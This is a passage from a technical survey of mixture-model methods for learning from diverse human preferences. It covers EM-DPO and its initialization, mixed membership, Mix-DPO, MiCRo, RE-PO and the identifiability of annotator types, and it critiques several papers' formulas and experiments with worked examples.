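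2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the few directions in which these lists vary most, and keep only those.
3. Run K-means on the shortened lists.
4. In each cluster, compute how often each item beats each other item, convert these rates into log-odds, and find the item scores whose differences match them best.

The researchers proved a bound on the error of this start. They assumed that rankings are complete, and that the types are equally common and value $L$ of the items differently and all the other items equally. One part of the error comes from estimating the scores and shrinks as the number of rankings grows. The other part comes from putting rankings in the wrong cluster. It doesn't shrink with more rankings, but it falls quickly as $L$ increases, because each ranking then gives more information about its author's type. The researchers did not determine how close a start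 must be for EM to reach the right answer.

In simulations with 100 items, only five of which distinguished the types, the spectral start was consistently more accurate than a random one. The researchers then ran four versions of EM from the spectral start to compare their M-steps. EM-LSR, the researchers' own version, maximizes the true weighted likelihood by repeatedly computing the long-run distribution of a Markov chain. EMM is Gormley and Murphy's algorithm, and EM-CML and EM-GMM maximize simpler substitutes for the likelihood. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out rankings, where higher is better, with the running time relative to EM-LSR in parentheses.

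| Rankings | EM-LSR | EM-CML | EM-GMM | EMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds of sushi | −13.6 (1) | −14.0 (0.03) | −13.8 (0.7) | −13.8 (1.6) |
| Candidates in the Irish constituency of Meath | −23.6 (1) | −23.9 (0.3) | −23.7 (20) | −23.6 (47) |
| 100 films | −326 (1) | −330 (2.3) | −332 (41) | timed out |
| 200 films | −787 (1) | −799 (3.2) | timed out | timed out |

EM-LSR was the most accurate or tied for most accurate on all four, and it was the fastest when there were many items. The film results need some caution because the researchers used an algorithm to fill in missing ratings before turning the ratings into rankings.

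The spectral start doesn't carry over directly to chatbot data because it requires everyone to rank the same items, and two annotators may never see the same prompt. A possible substitute is to fit a small set of reward weights for each annotator on top of shared features, as Park and colleagues did, and then cluster those weights. This would group people by what they prefer, but it requires enough comparisons from each person.

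### Other remedies and their price

Clustering the text of preferred responses takes only one pass of a small model over the data, but the clusters may follow topic or style instead of preference. Subtracting the rejected response's embedding (the list of numbers that represents its text) from the preferred one's would remove much of the influence of topic. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that EM-DPO is sensitive to its starting point. They suggest, but didn't test, initially grouping annotators by demographics or having a language model make the first guess at their types. Demographic grouping takes almost no extra work if the developer already has the data, and it gives EM a useful start if the groups correlate even weakly with the true types. But with many comparisons per annotator, EM could get stuck in a split that reflects age or country more than the largest differences in preference.

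Restarts are the most general remedy, but they take the most compute. The developer runs EM from several starting points and keeps the result with the highest log-likelihood on held-out comparisons. Chidambaram and colleagues report that each DPO run takes about 15 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. If four policies each need one run per round for five rounds, a single start takes five hours, and the 31 starts from the rough calculation above would take more than six days. A developer could avoid most of this time by trying the starts on a small model and passing only the best grouping of annotators to the large one.

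Restarts can't help when the data don't identify the types. Li and colleagues ran EM-DPO and MaxMin-RLHF with four types and three random seeds on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks responses by four criteria. Both methods sorted about 27% of the rankings correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and the results varied by about two percentage points or less. This consistency suggests that the failure came from the data or the model rather than from unlucky starting points.

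Another option is to start with more types than necessary and remove the surplus later. The extra starting models make it more likely that every real type has one nearby. Jin and colleagues cite Dasgupta and Schulman, who showed that a two-round version of EM with this kind of pruning can recover well-separated Gaussians. For language models, this method requires training additional policies, which adds modest overhead if each is only an adapter.

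Tempering acts on lock-in directly. It makes the early responsibilities less certain by dividing the log-odds by a temperature $\alpha$ above 1:

$$\gamma_{ik}\propto(\eta_k\,p_{ik})^{1/\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha=10$, an annotator's type that would otherwise be 99.9% certain is only about 66% certain. The developer lowers $\alpha$ to 1 as training proceeds. In the lock-in example, dividing the growth factors by $\alpha=5$ gives 1.57 for small differences in length and 0.81 for small differences in formality. EM would therefore abandon the formality split and find the length split, which survives when $\alpha$ returns to 1. With $\alpha$ above 7.84, however, no difference grows and the policies merge again. A developer with real data doesn't know the right range in advance, so they would have to lower $\alpha$ slowly, which takes more rounds.

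Bohne and colleagues recommend a schedule of this kind, with spread-out responsibilities early in training and confident ones later, but they don't test it. Their temperature formula also has a sign error. It subtracts the coefficient meant to spread the responsibilities out and adds the one meant to sharpen them. Maximizing their stated objective gives the opposite signs. Code that follows the printed formula would sharpen the responsibilities in the first phase, when lock-in is most likely.

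## Types attached to prompts or single comparisons, 2025

EM-DPO gives each annotator one fixed type. Several methods from 2025 instead attach types to single comparisons or make them depend on the prompt. All of these methods use fractional responsibilities, so people often call them "soft" assignment, but the fractions mean different things.

### Three kinds of fractional weight

Let $p_{ijk}$ be the probability that a member of type $k$ would make annotator $i$'s $j$-th choice. Three models then differ in where they put the sum over types:

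| Assumption | Likelihood | Responsibility | Update of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator has one type | $\prod_i\sum_k\eta_k\prod_j p_{ijk}$ | $\gamma_{ik}\propto\eta_k\prod_j p_{ijk}$ | $\eta_k=\frac1n\sum_i\gamma_{ik}$ |
| Mixed membership: each annotator has personal proportions $\lambda_{ik}$ | $\prod_i\prod_j\sum_k\lambda_{ik}\,p_{ijk}$ | $\gamma_{ijk}\propto\lambda_{ik}\,p_{ijk}$ | $\lambda_{ik}=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_j\gamma_{ijk}$ |
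| The weights depend on the prompt | $\prod_i\prod_j\sum_k w_k(x_{ij})\,p_{ijk}$ | $\gamma_{ijk}\propto w_k(x_{ij})\,p_{ijk}$ | Train $w$ to minimize $-\sum_{i,j,k}\gamma_{ijk}\log w_k(x_{ij})$ |

In all three, the M-step trains each type's model with the usual loss and weights every comparison by its responsibility.

If each annotator has one type, the fractions reflect the developer's uncertainty about which type it is, and they approach 0 or 1 as the annotator makes more comparisons. Under mixed membership, the proportions describe how often the person follows each type, so someone who follows type 1 in 60% of their choices will still have a proportion near 0.6 after a thousand comparisons. Prompt-dependent weights describe the subject matter. Two annotators who disagree about the same prompt start with the same weights, so a developer can't use these weights to learn which annotator prefers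 what.

The models also predict different data. In the earlier example with a 70% majority and a 30% minority, 15.4% of annotators vote for B all three times if each person has one fixed type, compared with 3.0% if everyone redraws a type at every vote. Mixed membership can give any share between these two. If each person's type proportions are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the share is 8.7%.

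The earlier annotator's three choices had probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4 under type 1, and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7 under type 2. With mixed membership, the E-step computes responsibilities separately for each choice. Starting from equal proportions, the responsibilities of type 1 are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.36, and their average, 0.61, becomes the annotator's new proportion for type 1. In the model with one type per annotator, the responsibility of type 1 was 0.80 for all three choices, including the third, which is more probable under type 2.

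If the two models stay fixed and only the proportions keep updating, this annotator's proportion for type 1 converges to 1. Three choices are too few to estimate personal proportions by maximum likelihood, so practical methods put a prior on the proportions.

### Voters with partial membership

Gormley and Murphy (2009), in *A grade of membership model for rank data*, applied mixed membership to the 1997 Irish exit poll of 2,498 voters, letting each successive choice on a ballot come from a different voting bloc. They argued that this suits voters who ranked McAleese first and Banotti second, because assigning such a voter to either a pro-McAleese or a pro-Banotti bloc explains only half of the ballot.

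They fitted the model by sampling instead of EM. The sampler draws a bloc for each choice, using the responsibilities in the table as probabilities. It then draws the voter's proportions from a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are 0.5 for each bloc plus the number of choices assigned to that bloc. With four blocs, a voter's average proportion for a bloc is therefore

$$\frac{0.5+\text{choices credited to the bloc}}{2+\text{choices made}}.$$

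This formula explains the estimates for individual voters. One voter ranked only Scallon, Nally and Roche, and had a proportion of 0.68 for the anti-McAleese bloc. Three choices allow a value of at most $3.5/5=0.70$, so 0.68 is not evidence of partial membership. Another voter, who ranked only McAleese, had 0.36 and 0.32 for the two blocs that supported her. A single choice is too little data to tell whether this voter has mixed views or belongs fully to one of the two blocs.

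Sampling becomes slow with many people because each of them has their own parameters. Wang, Matsueda and Erosheva (2015), in *A Variational EM Method for Mixed Membership Models with Multivariate Rank Data*, developed a faster approximation. They used it for a 1990 survey in which nearly 12,000 Europeans ranked policies on drugs, alcoholism and AIDS. The exact E-step is intractable because the type of each choice depends on the person's proportions, which depend on all their other choices. Their variational E-step treats the two as independent and alternates between

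$$\gamma_{ijk}\propto e^{\Psi(\phi_{ik})}\,p_{ijk}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \phi_{ik}=\alpha_k+\sum_j\gamma_{ijk}.$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the prior's parameter for type $k$, and $\Psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. The factor $e^{\Psi(\phi)}$ is close to $\phi-\tfrac12$ unless $\phi$ is small, so the update resembles the one in the table but adds the prior and shrinks small memberships. The M-step also estimates $\alpha$ from the data, which greatly improved the fit to the Irish exit poll. The E-step uses the type models only through $p_{ijk}$, so it would also work with neural reward models.

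### Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO

Bohne and colleagues give every comparison its own type and don't use annotator identifiers. For one comparison, where type $k$ gives the observed choice probability $p_k$, their lower bound is

$$\log\sum_k w_k(x)\,p_k\;\ge\;\sum_k q_k\log p_k-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,w(x)\big).$$

This is the bound from the annotator mixture with a single comparison in place of a person's whole history.

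Mix-DPO uses one set of weights for all prompts and updates each weight to the average responsibility of its type. In MoE-DPO, where MoE stands for mixture of experts, a gating network computes the weights from the prompt, and training makes its output match the responsibilities. The best weights for a prompt are the average responsibilities of all comparisons on that prompt. Gormley and Murphy (2009), in *A mixture of experts model for rank data*, had earlier made the weights depend on characteristics of the voter. Bohne and colleagues similarly suggest giving the gate information about the user as well as the prompt.

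Their policy update contains a correction that EM-DPO doesn't have. They combine the experts into one policy, $\sum_k w_k\pi_k$, and define a pooled reward for it, $r=\log\sum_k w_k e^{r_k}$. To divide the objective among the experts, they replace each expert's reward with

$$\tilde r_k=r_k-\log\frac{q^{(r)}_k}{w_k},\qquad q^{(r)}_k=\frac{w_k e^{r_k}}{\sum_l w_l e^{r_l}}.$$

They intend the extra term to keep the experts that generate a response consistent with those that reward it. But by these definitions $q^{(r)}_k/w_k=e^{r_k}/e^{r}$, so the logarithm is $r_k-r$, and

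$$\tilde r_k=r_k-(r_k-r)=r.$$

The corrected reward equals the pooled reward for every expert. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one gives response A a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, while the other does the reverse. The pooled reward is $\log\frac{e+1}{2}\approx0.62$ for both responses. After the correction, both experts give both responses this reward, so neither favors the response its type prefers. Experts that share a reference model, as in the paper's experiments, would all have the same best policy. The theorem in the main text gives the best policy in terms of $r_k$, but its proof derives it in terms of $\tilde r_k$.

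Leaving out the correction restores weighted DPO, in which the policies can differ. *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, a poster by Bohne, Polak and colleagues about the same method, leaves it out but weights each expert's DPO loss by $w_k(x)$ instead of by the responsibility. If two people choose opposite responses to the same prompt, both comparisons therefore get the same weight in each expert's training, so the experts can specialize by prompt but not by preference.

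### The review-writing experiments

Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 25,000 openings of film reviews. They labeled preferences according to three criteria: positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. One version shared a network among three output heads, and another trained three separate models. They then scored continuations of 10,000 test prompts:

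| Policy | Sentiment | Informativeness | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.610 | 0.363 | 0.216 |
| Three heads combined | 0.654 | 0.326 | 0.241 |
| Three heads combined, weights fixed at 1/3 | 0.646 | 0.318 | 0.239 |
| Highest score by any one head | 0.720 | 0.396 | 0.267 |
| Three separate models combined | 0.664 | 0.350 | 0.465 or 0.232 |
| Highest score by any one separate model | 0.747 | 0.390 | 0.243 |

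The main text and the appendix give different grammar scores for the combined separate models. The appendix's score of 0.232 is more plausible because the three models individually score between 0.198 and 0.243. The main text and the appendix also differ on whether these models were trained for one pass through the data or three.

The combined heads scored higher than plain DPO on sentiment and grammar but lower on informativeness, where they also scored below every single head. Learning the mixture weights instead of fixing them at one third made little difference. Each of the three heads also scored at least slightly higher than plain DPO on sentiment, so some of the gain may come from the added parameters rather than from separating the criteria.

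The MoE-DPO experiment added 25,000 pairs of book reviews. A linear gate, trained beforehand to distinguish book prompts from film prompts with about 65% accuracy, set the mixture weights. Plain DPO had sentiment scores of 0.603 on films and 0.648 on books. The shared network scored 0.638 and 0.709 with the gate frozen, and 0.639 and 0.734 when the gate was trained further. Both tasks rewarded positive sentiment, so the experiment tested whether experts can specialize by subject, but not whether they can serve people who disagree. The poster describes a test closer to the latter, using Llama 3.2 1B and simulated users who valued helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. It reports that MoE-DPO won more often than the alternative, with GPT-4o as the judge.

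### How little one comparison reveals

The average responsibilities of about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35 mentioned earlier come from the three-criterion experiment. Bohne and colleagues say they averaged each head's responsibility over comparisons from its corresponding criterion, and they interpret the small differences from one third as specialization. If the averages were computed that way, one head received less than a third of the responsibility for its own criterion.

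Such small changes don't prove that the heads failed to learn, because even exact models would produce responsibilities close to one third. Suppose that the right type prefers the better response with probability 0.7 and that the other two types are indifferent. After a typical choice, the responsibility of the right type is $0.7/(0.7+0.5+0.5)=0.41$. After an untypical choice it is $0.3/1.3=0.23$. The average is

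$$0.7\times0.41+0.3\times0.23\approx0.36.$$

If the right type always chose the better response, the average would still be only 0.50.

AnnotIdentifiers make it easier to infer annotators' types because they link comparisons made by the same person. If two equally common types choose a long response with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, one comparison gives the right type an average responsibility of 0.58. With twenty comparisons by the same person, the average rises to 0.95. A method that treats each comparison separately discards this information, so its policies train on data that heavily mixes the types even when its estimates are correct.

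### MiCRo

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, add a second stage in which a small amount of context shows what each user wants. The first stage trains a mixture of Bradley-Terry reward models with prompt-dependent weights $f_k(x)$ by minimizing the average of

$$-\log\sum_k f_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_w)-r_k(x,y_l)\big)+0.5\sum_k f_k(x)\log f_k(x).$$

The last term is smallest when all weights are equal, so it helps keep the router (the network that computes the weights) from sending everything to one head. Training has no separate E-step, which has the same effect as recomputing the responsibilities before every gradient step. Each reward head is a single linear layer on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter reward model.

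The training data came from HelpSteer2 and RPR, two datasets with separate ratings of responses for qualities such as correctness, verbosity or humor. Shen and colleagues turned each quality's ratings into comparisons, mixed them and removed the quality labels. A type here is therefore a quality that someone might judge by, not a group of people. They also dropped training pairs that had the same ranking on every quality, which makes the types easier to separate.

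The motivation for the mixture is a theorem that a single Bradley-Terry model has an irreducible error. The lower bound on this error depends on how much the types differ in their average choice probability over pairs of responses. But the setup draws both responses independently from the same language model, so by symmetry every type's average is one half, and this part of the bound is zero. Measuring the types' disagreement separately for each pair fixes this. Even then, the bound compares a single reward model with one that is given the type behind each comparison, and a mixture isn't given this information either.

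In the second stage, the reward heads stay fixed and the router also receives a statement of what the user wants, such as clear and easy-to-follow instructions. For each of 50 labeled comparisons per quality, an algorithm called Hedge computes target weights,

$$\omega_k\propto f_k(x,c)\,p_k^{1/\tau},$$

where $c$ is the context and $p_k$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to the observed choice. The router then learns to predict these targets. With $\tau=1$, they would be ordinary responsibilities. Shen and colleagues used $\tau=0.001$ for HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 for RPR, which makes the targets almost completely hard. At 0.001, a head that gives the choice a probability of 0.70 gets nearly two million times the weight of one that gives it 0.69, if they start equal. The router softens this somewhat by learning from several comparisons with similar context.

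| Average accuracy on test comparisons | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward head | 0.763 | 0.659 |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 0.760 | 0.784 |
| MiCRo with its router | 0.783 | 0.822 |
| MiCRo, best head for each quality | 0.811 | 0.921 |

The individual heads' results are good evidence that a mixture can separate opposed criteria without labels. On RPR, one head was right on 100% of clarity comparisons but only 33% of creativity ones, while another scored 28% and 90%. The averages in the bottom row are somewhat optimistic because the head was chosen using the test data, and each RPR quality has only 53 to 104 test pairs.

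The router often failed to pick the best head. For creativity it scored 0.629, lower than the single reward head's 0.681, although one of its heads reached 0.903. Tripling the number of labeled examples raised the router's score only to 0.667. The large overall gain on RPR is also partly due to a weak baseline. A single head trained on preference-700K, a much larger general dataset, scored 0.800 on the same test without being told what the user wanted, and MiCRo trained on that dataset scored 0.811.

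### RE-PO and labels that may be wrong

Disagreement can also come from mistakes. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every comparison has one correct answer and use EM to infer whether each label is correct. Annotator $i$ gives the correct label with probability $c_i$, the annotator's reliability. If $\Delta=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$, the probability of the observed label is

$$c_i\,\sigma(\Delta)+(1-c_i)\,\sigma(-\Delta).$$

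The second term covers the case where the annotator meant to choose the other response. But $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is also the probability that someone with the reward function $-r$ would sincerely make the observed choice. RE-PO is therefore a mixed-membership model with two types, whose rewards are $r$ and $-r$, and $c_i$ is the annotator's proportion for the first type. The EM updates match too. The E-step computes the probability that a label is correct,

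$$u_{ij}=\frac{c_i\,\sigma(\Delta_{ij})}{c_i\,\sigma(\Delta_{ij})+(1-c_i)\,\sigma(-\Delta_{ij})},$$

and the M-step sets $c_i$ to the average of $u_{ij}$ over the annotator's comparisons. The policy trains on the observed label with weight $u_{ij}$ and on the reversed label with weight $1-u_{ij}$. In practice, Cao and colleagues update $c_i$ gradually after each batch.

Suppose an annotator has a reliability of 0.8 and makes a choice to which the current policy gives a probability of 0.1. The label is correct with probability $u_{ij}=0.08/(0.08+0.18)=0.31$. The combined push on $\Delta$ is proportional to $u_{ij}-\sigma(\Delta_{ij})$, which is $0.31-0.10=0.21$ here, compared with 0.90 under plain DPO. Training still moves toward the observed label, but much more weakly. Cao and colleagues say that a probability this low reverses the direction of training, but that happens only if the annotator's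 reliability is below one half.

On AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers against a reference model's, adding RE-PO to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral 7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama 3 8B. These runs had no annotator identifiers, so all labels shared one reliability. With MultiPref, which has 227 identified annotators, the rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. The largest gain depended on tuning the initial reliability. Mistral reached 35.5% with a value of 0.9 and about 31% with the three other values tested.

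Some of the labels that RE-PO gave a low probability of being correct do look like mistakes. In one example, the response was supposed to be only a category number, but the preferred response followed the number with a long series of unrelated problems and solutions. RE-PO estimated a 0.037 probability that this label was correct.

### Mistakes and differences in taste

The same calculation can treat a sincere preference as a mistake. Suppose most annotators like detailed answers, while a minority likes short ones but agrees with the majority about everything else. RE-PO might give members of the minority a reliability of 0.8. If one of them picks a short answer that has only a 10% chance of being preferred under the policy, RE-PO puts the probability of a mistake at 69%. A mixed-membership model with a free second reward function could use the same choice to learn what the minority wants,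 but RE-PO can't because its second type only reverses the first type's preferences.

Labeling errors and differences in taste predict different patterns of disagreement. In RE-PO, an annotator is equally likely to mislabel any comparison, whereas differences in taste produce disagreements that cluster around particular features, such as length. To test which explanation fits better, a developer could fit the model once with the second reward fixed at $-r$ and once with it free, then compare the likelihood of held-out comparisons under each fit. A higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't show which explanation is right, because a single judge can score a policy higher for ignoring the minority.

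Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe careless annotators differently. Their users express a real preference with probability $a$, their attentiveness, and otherwise toss a coin. If $p$ is the probability that an attentive user makes a given choice, the observed probability is

$$a\,p+\frac{1-a}{2}.$$

This is RE-PO's formula with $a=2c-1$, so an annotator who is 90% reliable in RE-PO is 80% attentive here. The data can't show whether the remaining choices came from a type with opposite preferences or from an indifferent one.

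Attentiveness is also hard to separate from the strength of a preference. Cai and Li note that a fully attentive user who prefers one model's answers with probability 0.6 produces the same data as a user with attentiveness 0.2 who prefers them with probability 1. They address this by showing users responses from two language models and assuming that attentive users all prefer the stronger model at the same known rate. The method treats users who choose it less often as careless and removes their labels, so it would also remove the labels of an attentive user who likes the weaker model's style.

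## What comparisons can and cannot reveal about types, 2025 and 2026

Different populations can produce exactly the same choices, as Cai and Li's attentive and careless users do. A mixture is identifiable if only one set of types and mixture weights predicts a given distribution of data, ignoring how the types are numbered. If a mixture isn't identifiable, more annotators can't help, because a wrong set of types and weights fits the data as well as the right one. The developer then needs a different kind of data or a stronger assumption about rewards.

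### How opposed types cancel out

Suppose half of the annotators have the reward function $r$, the other half have $-r$, and each makes one comparison. If $\Delta$ is the difference in $r$ between two responses, the share of annotators who choose the first one is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\Delta)=\tfrac12,$$

because $\sigma(-\Delta)=1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Every pair of responses gets a 50–50 vote, exactly as if all annotators were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues use this example to prove that single comparisons can't identify types. The votes don't even show what the two halves disagree about, since any other function in place of $r$ would produce the same result.

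When opposing groups of annotators differ in size, their votes partly cancel. If 40% of annotators have the reward function $r$ and 10% have $-r$, the votes look as if 30% had $r$ and 20% were indifferent.

The failure is narrower when every type's reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r_k=w_k\cdot\psi$. The logistic function equals one half plus an odd function, so types with weights $w$ and $-w$ push every vote share in opposite directions by the same amount. If the comparisons cover a rich enough range of feature differences, the vote shares therefore determine how much more common each $w$ is than $-w$. When no two types are exact opposites, this determines how common each type is. People who disagree about length but all want correct answers meet this condition, because the exact opposite of any of them would want incorrect answers. Types that are nearly opposite still take a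 great deal of data to separate.

Anonymous votes reveal much less if no assumption links the rewards of different responses. Shirali and colleagues proved that such votes can't even establish which response has the higher average reward. Suppose 70% of annotators choose A over B with probability 0.7 and the other 30% do so with probability 0.1. A wins 52% of the votes, but B's average reward is higher by 0.07. If every annotator instead chose A with probability 0.52, A would win the same share of votes but have the higher average reward, by 0.08.

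Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much this ignorance can cost. In their model, each response has a utility between 0 and 1 for each person, and the probability of choosing one response over another is $\sigma(b\,\Delta u)$, where $\Delta u$ is the difference in utility and $b$ measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison, then for every training method there are populations in which the best policy's average utility exceeds that of the trained policy by a factor of about

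$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

At $b=5$, people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 99.3% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. As $b$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1, because choice probabilities become almost linear in utility and the vote share reveals the average. The factor describes a worst case, and typical populations may lose much less. Collecting several comparisons per person doesn't improve the bound for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, which ignores who made which comparison.

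### What a second and third answer add

Linking answers by the same person removes the cancellation. Take two equally common types that choose a long response over a short one with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and ask each annotator to make two such comparisons. The share who choose the long response both times is

$$\tfrac12\times0.8^2+\tfrac12\times0.2^2=0.34,$$

compared with 0.25 if everyone is indifferent. The same is true of the short response, so 68% of annotators make the same choice twice, instead of 50%. With about 30 annotators, this gap already amounts to two standard errors.

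Two answers from each annotator can reveal that people differ, but they don't determine the types. Suppose that half of annotators choose the long response with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. In a second population, 36% choose it with probability 0.9 and 64% with probability 0.275. Both populations choose the long response 50% of the time overall and twice in a row 34% of the time. A third answer distinguishes them, because 26.0% of annotators in the first population choose the long response all three times, compared with 27.6% in the second. But it would take about 3,000 annotators for that difference to reach two standard errors, so a mixture can be identifiable in principle and still need far more data than a developer has.

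Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person for the more modest purpose of estimating how much reward differences vary between people. They divide the variance of the choice probabilities by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average reward difference. In the example with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, this gives $(0.34-0.5^2)/0.25^2=1.44$, while the true variance is 1.92. The formula approximates the logistic function with a straight line, so it can be far off when people disagree strongly. Still, they proved that most practical estimation methods can't recover this variance from anonymous data. The method doesn't require anyone to judge the same pair twice, because a model trained on linked answers can predict how often a person would make any two choices together.

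A general result for many answers per person follows from a theorem by Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), which Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, restate. Suppose each person belongs to one of $K$ types and provides three observations that are independent given the type, with $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$ possible outcomes. The types and mixture weights are generically identifiable if

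$$\min(K,n_1)+\min(K,n_2)+\min(K,n_3)\ge 2K+2.$$

"Generically" means that exceptions exist but are so rare that a set of types drawn at random has zero probability of being one.

To apply the theorem to comparisons, divide each person's answers into three blocks and treat each block as one observation. A block of $b$ answers has $2^b$ possible outcomes. Two blocks of at least $\log_2K$ answers each contribute $K$ to the sum, and one further answer contributes 2. The number of comparisons needed from each person is therefore

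$$2\lceil\log_2K\rceil+1,$$

which is three for two types, five for four types and nine for twelve. For two types, the count of unknowns also works out. Three binary answers have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers, and there are seven unknowns: one mixture weight and six choice probabilities.

This is encouraging for methods that pool comparisons by annotator, but it rests on several assumptions:

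- Everyone answers the same questions, and enough people do so to estimate how common each pattern of answers is.
- Each person has one fixed type, and their answers are otherwise independent.
- The developer knows the largest possible number of types.
- The types differ on enough of the questions. Two types that differ on only two questions are an exception to the theorem, however many other questions people answer.
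- Each type can have any choice probability for each question. A reward function restricts these probabilities, and the permitted combinations could in principle all be exceptions.

Chatbot data usually violate the first assumption because annotators see different prompts, so the reward model has to relate one prompt to another. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that if rewards are linear in $d$ known features, a person's weights can be computed from their choice probabilities on $d$ comparisons with linearly independent feature differences. But a single choice shows only which response won, so estimating those probabilities takes many more than $d$ answers. The number of answers needed also grows with the complexity of the reward model, and a language model has thousands of features.

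### One choice among three responses

A developer who can get only one answer from each person could ask each one to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half of the annotators give response A a reward of 2 and the other half give it −2, while everyone gives B and C a reward of 0. Every pairwise vote splits 50–50. But in a choice among all three, annotators who like A choose it 79% of the time and those who dislike it choose it 6% of the time, for an average of 42.5%. If everyone were indifferent, A would get 33.3%, and from that starting point the first group can raise its share by more than the second can lower it.

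A series expansion shows the difference more generally. If a person gives one response a small reward $u$ and the others a reward of zero, the probability of choosing it is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac{u}{4}-\tfrac{u^3}{48}+\dots\quad\text{(two responses)},\qquad \tfrac13+\tfrac{2u}{9}+\tfrac{u^2}{27}+\dots\quad\text{(three responses)}.$$

The series for two responses has no $u^2$ term. The series for three responses does, so averaging it over the population includes the average of $u^2$, which distinguishes opposed types from indifferent ones.

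Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 for economic models of consumer choice. Under this theorem, if an unlimited number of people each choose once among three or more options, their choices determine the whole distribution of the weights $w$, which may have any number of types or be continuous. The theorem requires that rewards be linear in known features, that the features of all responses vary continuously around zero, and that a person's weights be independent of the prompts and responses they see. The moments of $w$ (the averages of its powers) also must not grow too fast, a condition that always holds for a finite number of types.

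Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with MPI, a collection of 990 phrases, each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. Each simulated user made one choice, picking the phrase that best fitted their personality from either two or three phrases. Personalities P1 and P2 had opposite weights, (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5) and (−3, 0, −2, 0, 2.5), and 30% of users had each. The remaining 40% had personality P3, with weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). The table shows the accuracy of the resulting policies.

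| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| K-means plus DPO, two phrases | 0.544 | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| K-means plus DPO, three phrases | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.591 |
| EM-DPO, two phrases | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, three phrases | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| DPO with true labels | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

With two phrases, P1 and P2 cancel out and 60% of the population looks indifferent. As the theory predicts, EM-DPO did little better than guessing for that 60%. Its population-weighted accuracy was 0.580, the same as plain DPO's. With three phrases it rose to 0.604, closing only about 15% of the gap between plain DPO and DPO with true labels. Among the methods without labels, plain DPO was still the best for P3.

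The gain for P1 and P2 is weak evidence for the theorem. If each accuracy again comes from 256 examples, its standard error is about 0.03, while the gains were 0.069 and 0.034. A choice among three phrases also gives more information than a choice between two, since the winner beats two alternatives. K-means plus DPO improved slightly with three phrases too, although it doesn't use the choice probabilities to find groups. Giving the two-phrase version twice as many users would help separate the effect of this extra information from the effect the theorem predicts. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because the phrases' features take only three values instead of varying continuously.

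### Rankings and the 2K − 1 condition

MoPLEx, the Plackett-Luce mixture from August 2026, starts from a result that seems to contradict the theorem about three choices. It uses the same EM steps as EM-DPO but gives each ranking, rather than each annotator, its own hidden type. Li and colleagues argue that such a mixture of $K$ types is not identifiable from rankings of $m$ responses if

$$m\le 2K-1.$$

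By this condition, rankings of three responses are too short for two types, and rankings of seven are too short for four.

The condition comes from Zhao and colleagues, who proved it for rankings of one fixed set of items. A small example shows how it works. Suppose everyone considers B and C equally good, and annotators differ only in how often they rank A first:

| Population | Types | A first | A second | A last |
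|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% rank A first with probability 0.2, and 80% with probability 0.6 | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Two | 70% rank A first with probability 0.4, and 30% with probability 0.8 | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

B and C are interchangeable, so these three shares determine the frequency of every ranking, and no number of rankings of A, B and C can distinguish the two populations. The general proof uses the same construction. If types differ only in how they value one of $m$ items, each type's predictions reduce to $m$ numbers, one for each position that item can take. The proof takes $2K$ such types, which is more than $m$, so some weighted combination of their predictions adds up to zero. Zhao and colleagues found a combination with $K$ positive and $K$ negative weights. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two mixtures of $K$ types with identical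 predictions.

In *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), Zhao and Xia extended the result to people who only pick a favorite. When they pick from three or fewer items, even two types aren't identifiable. Fox and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a choice among three is enough to identify any number of types.

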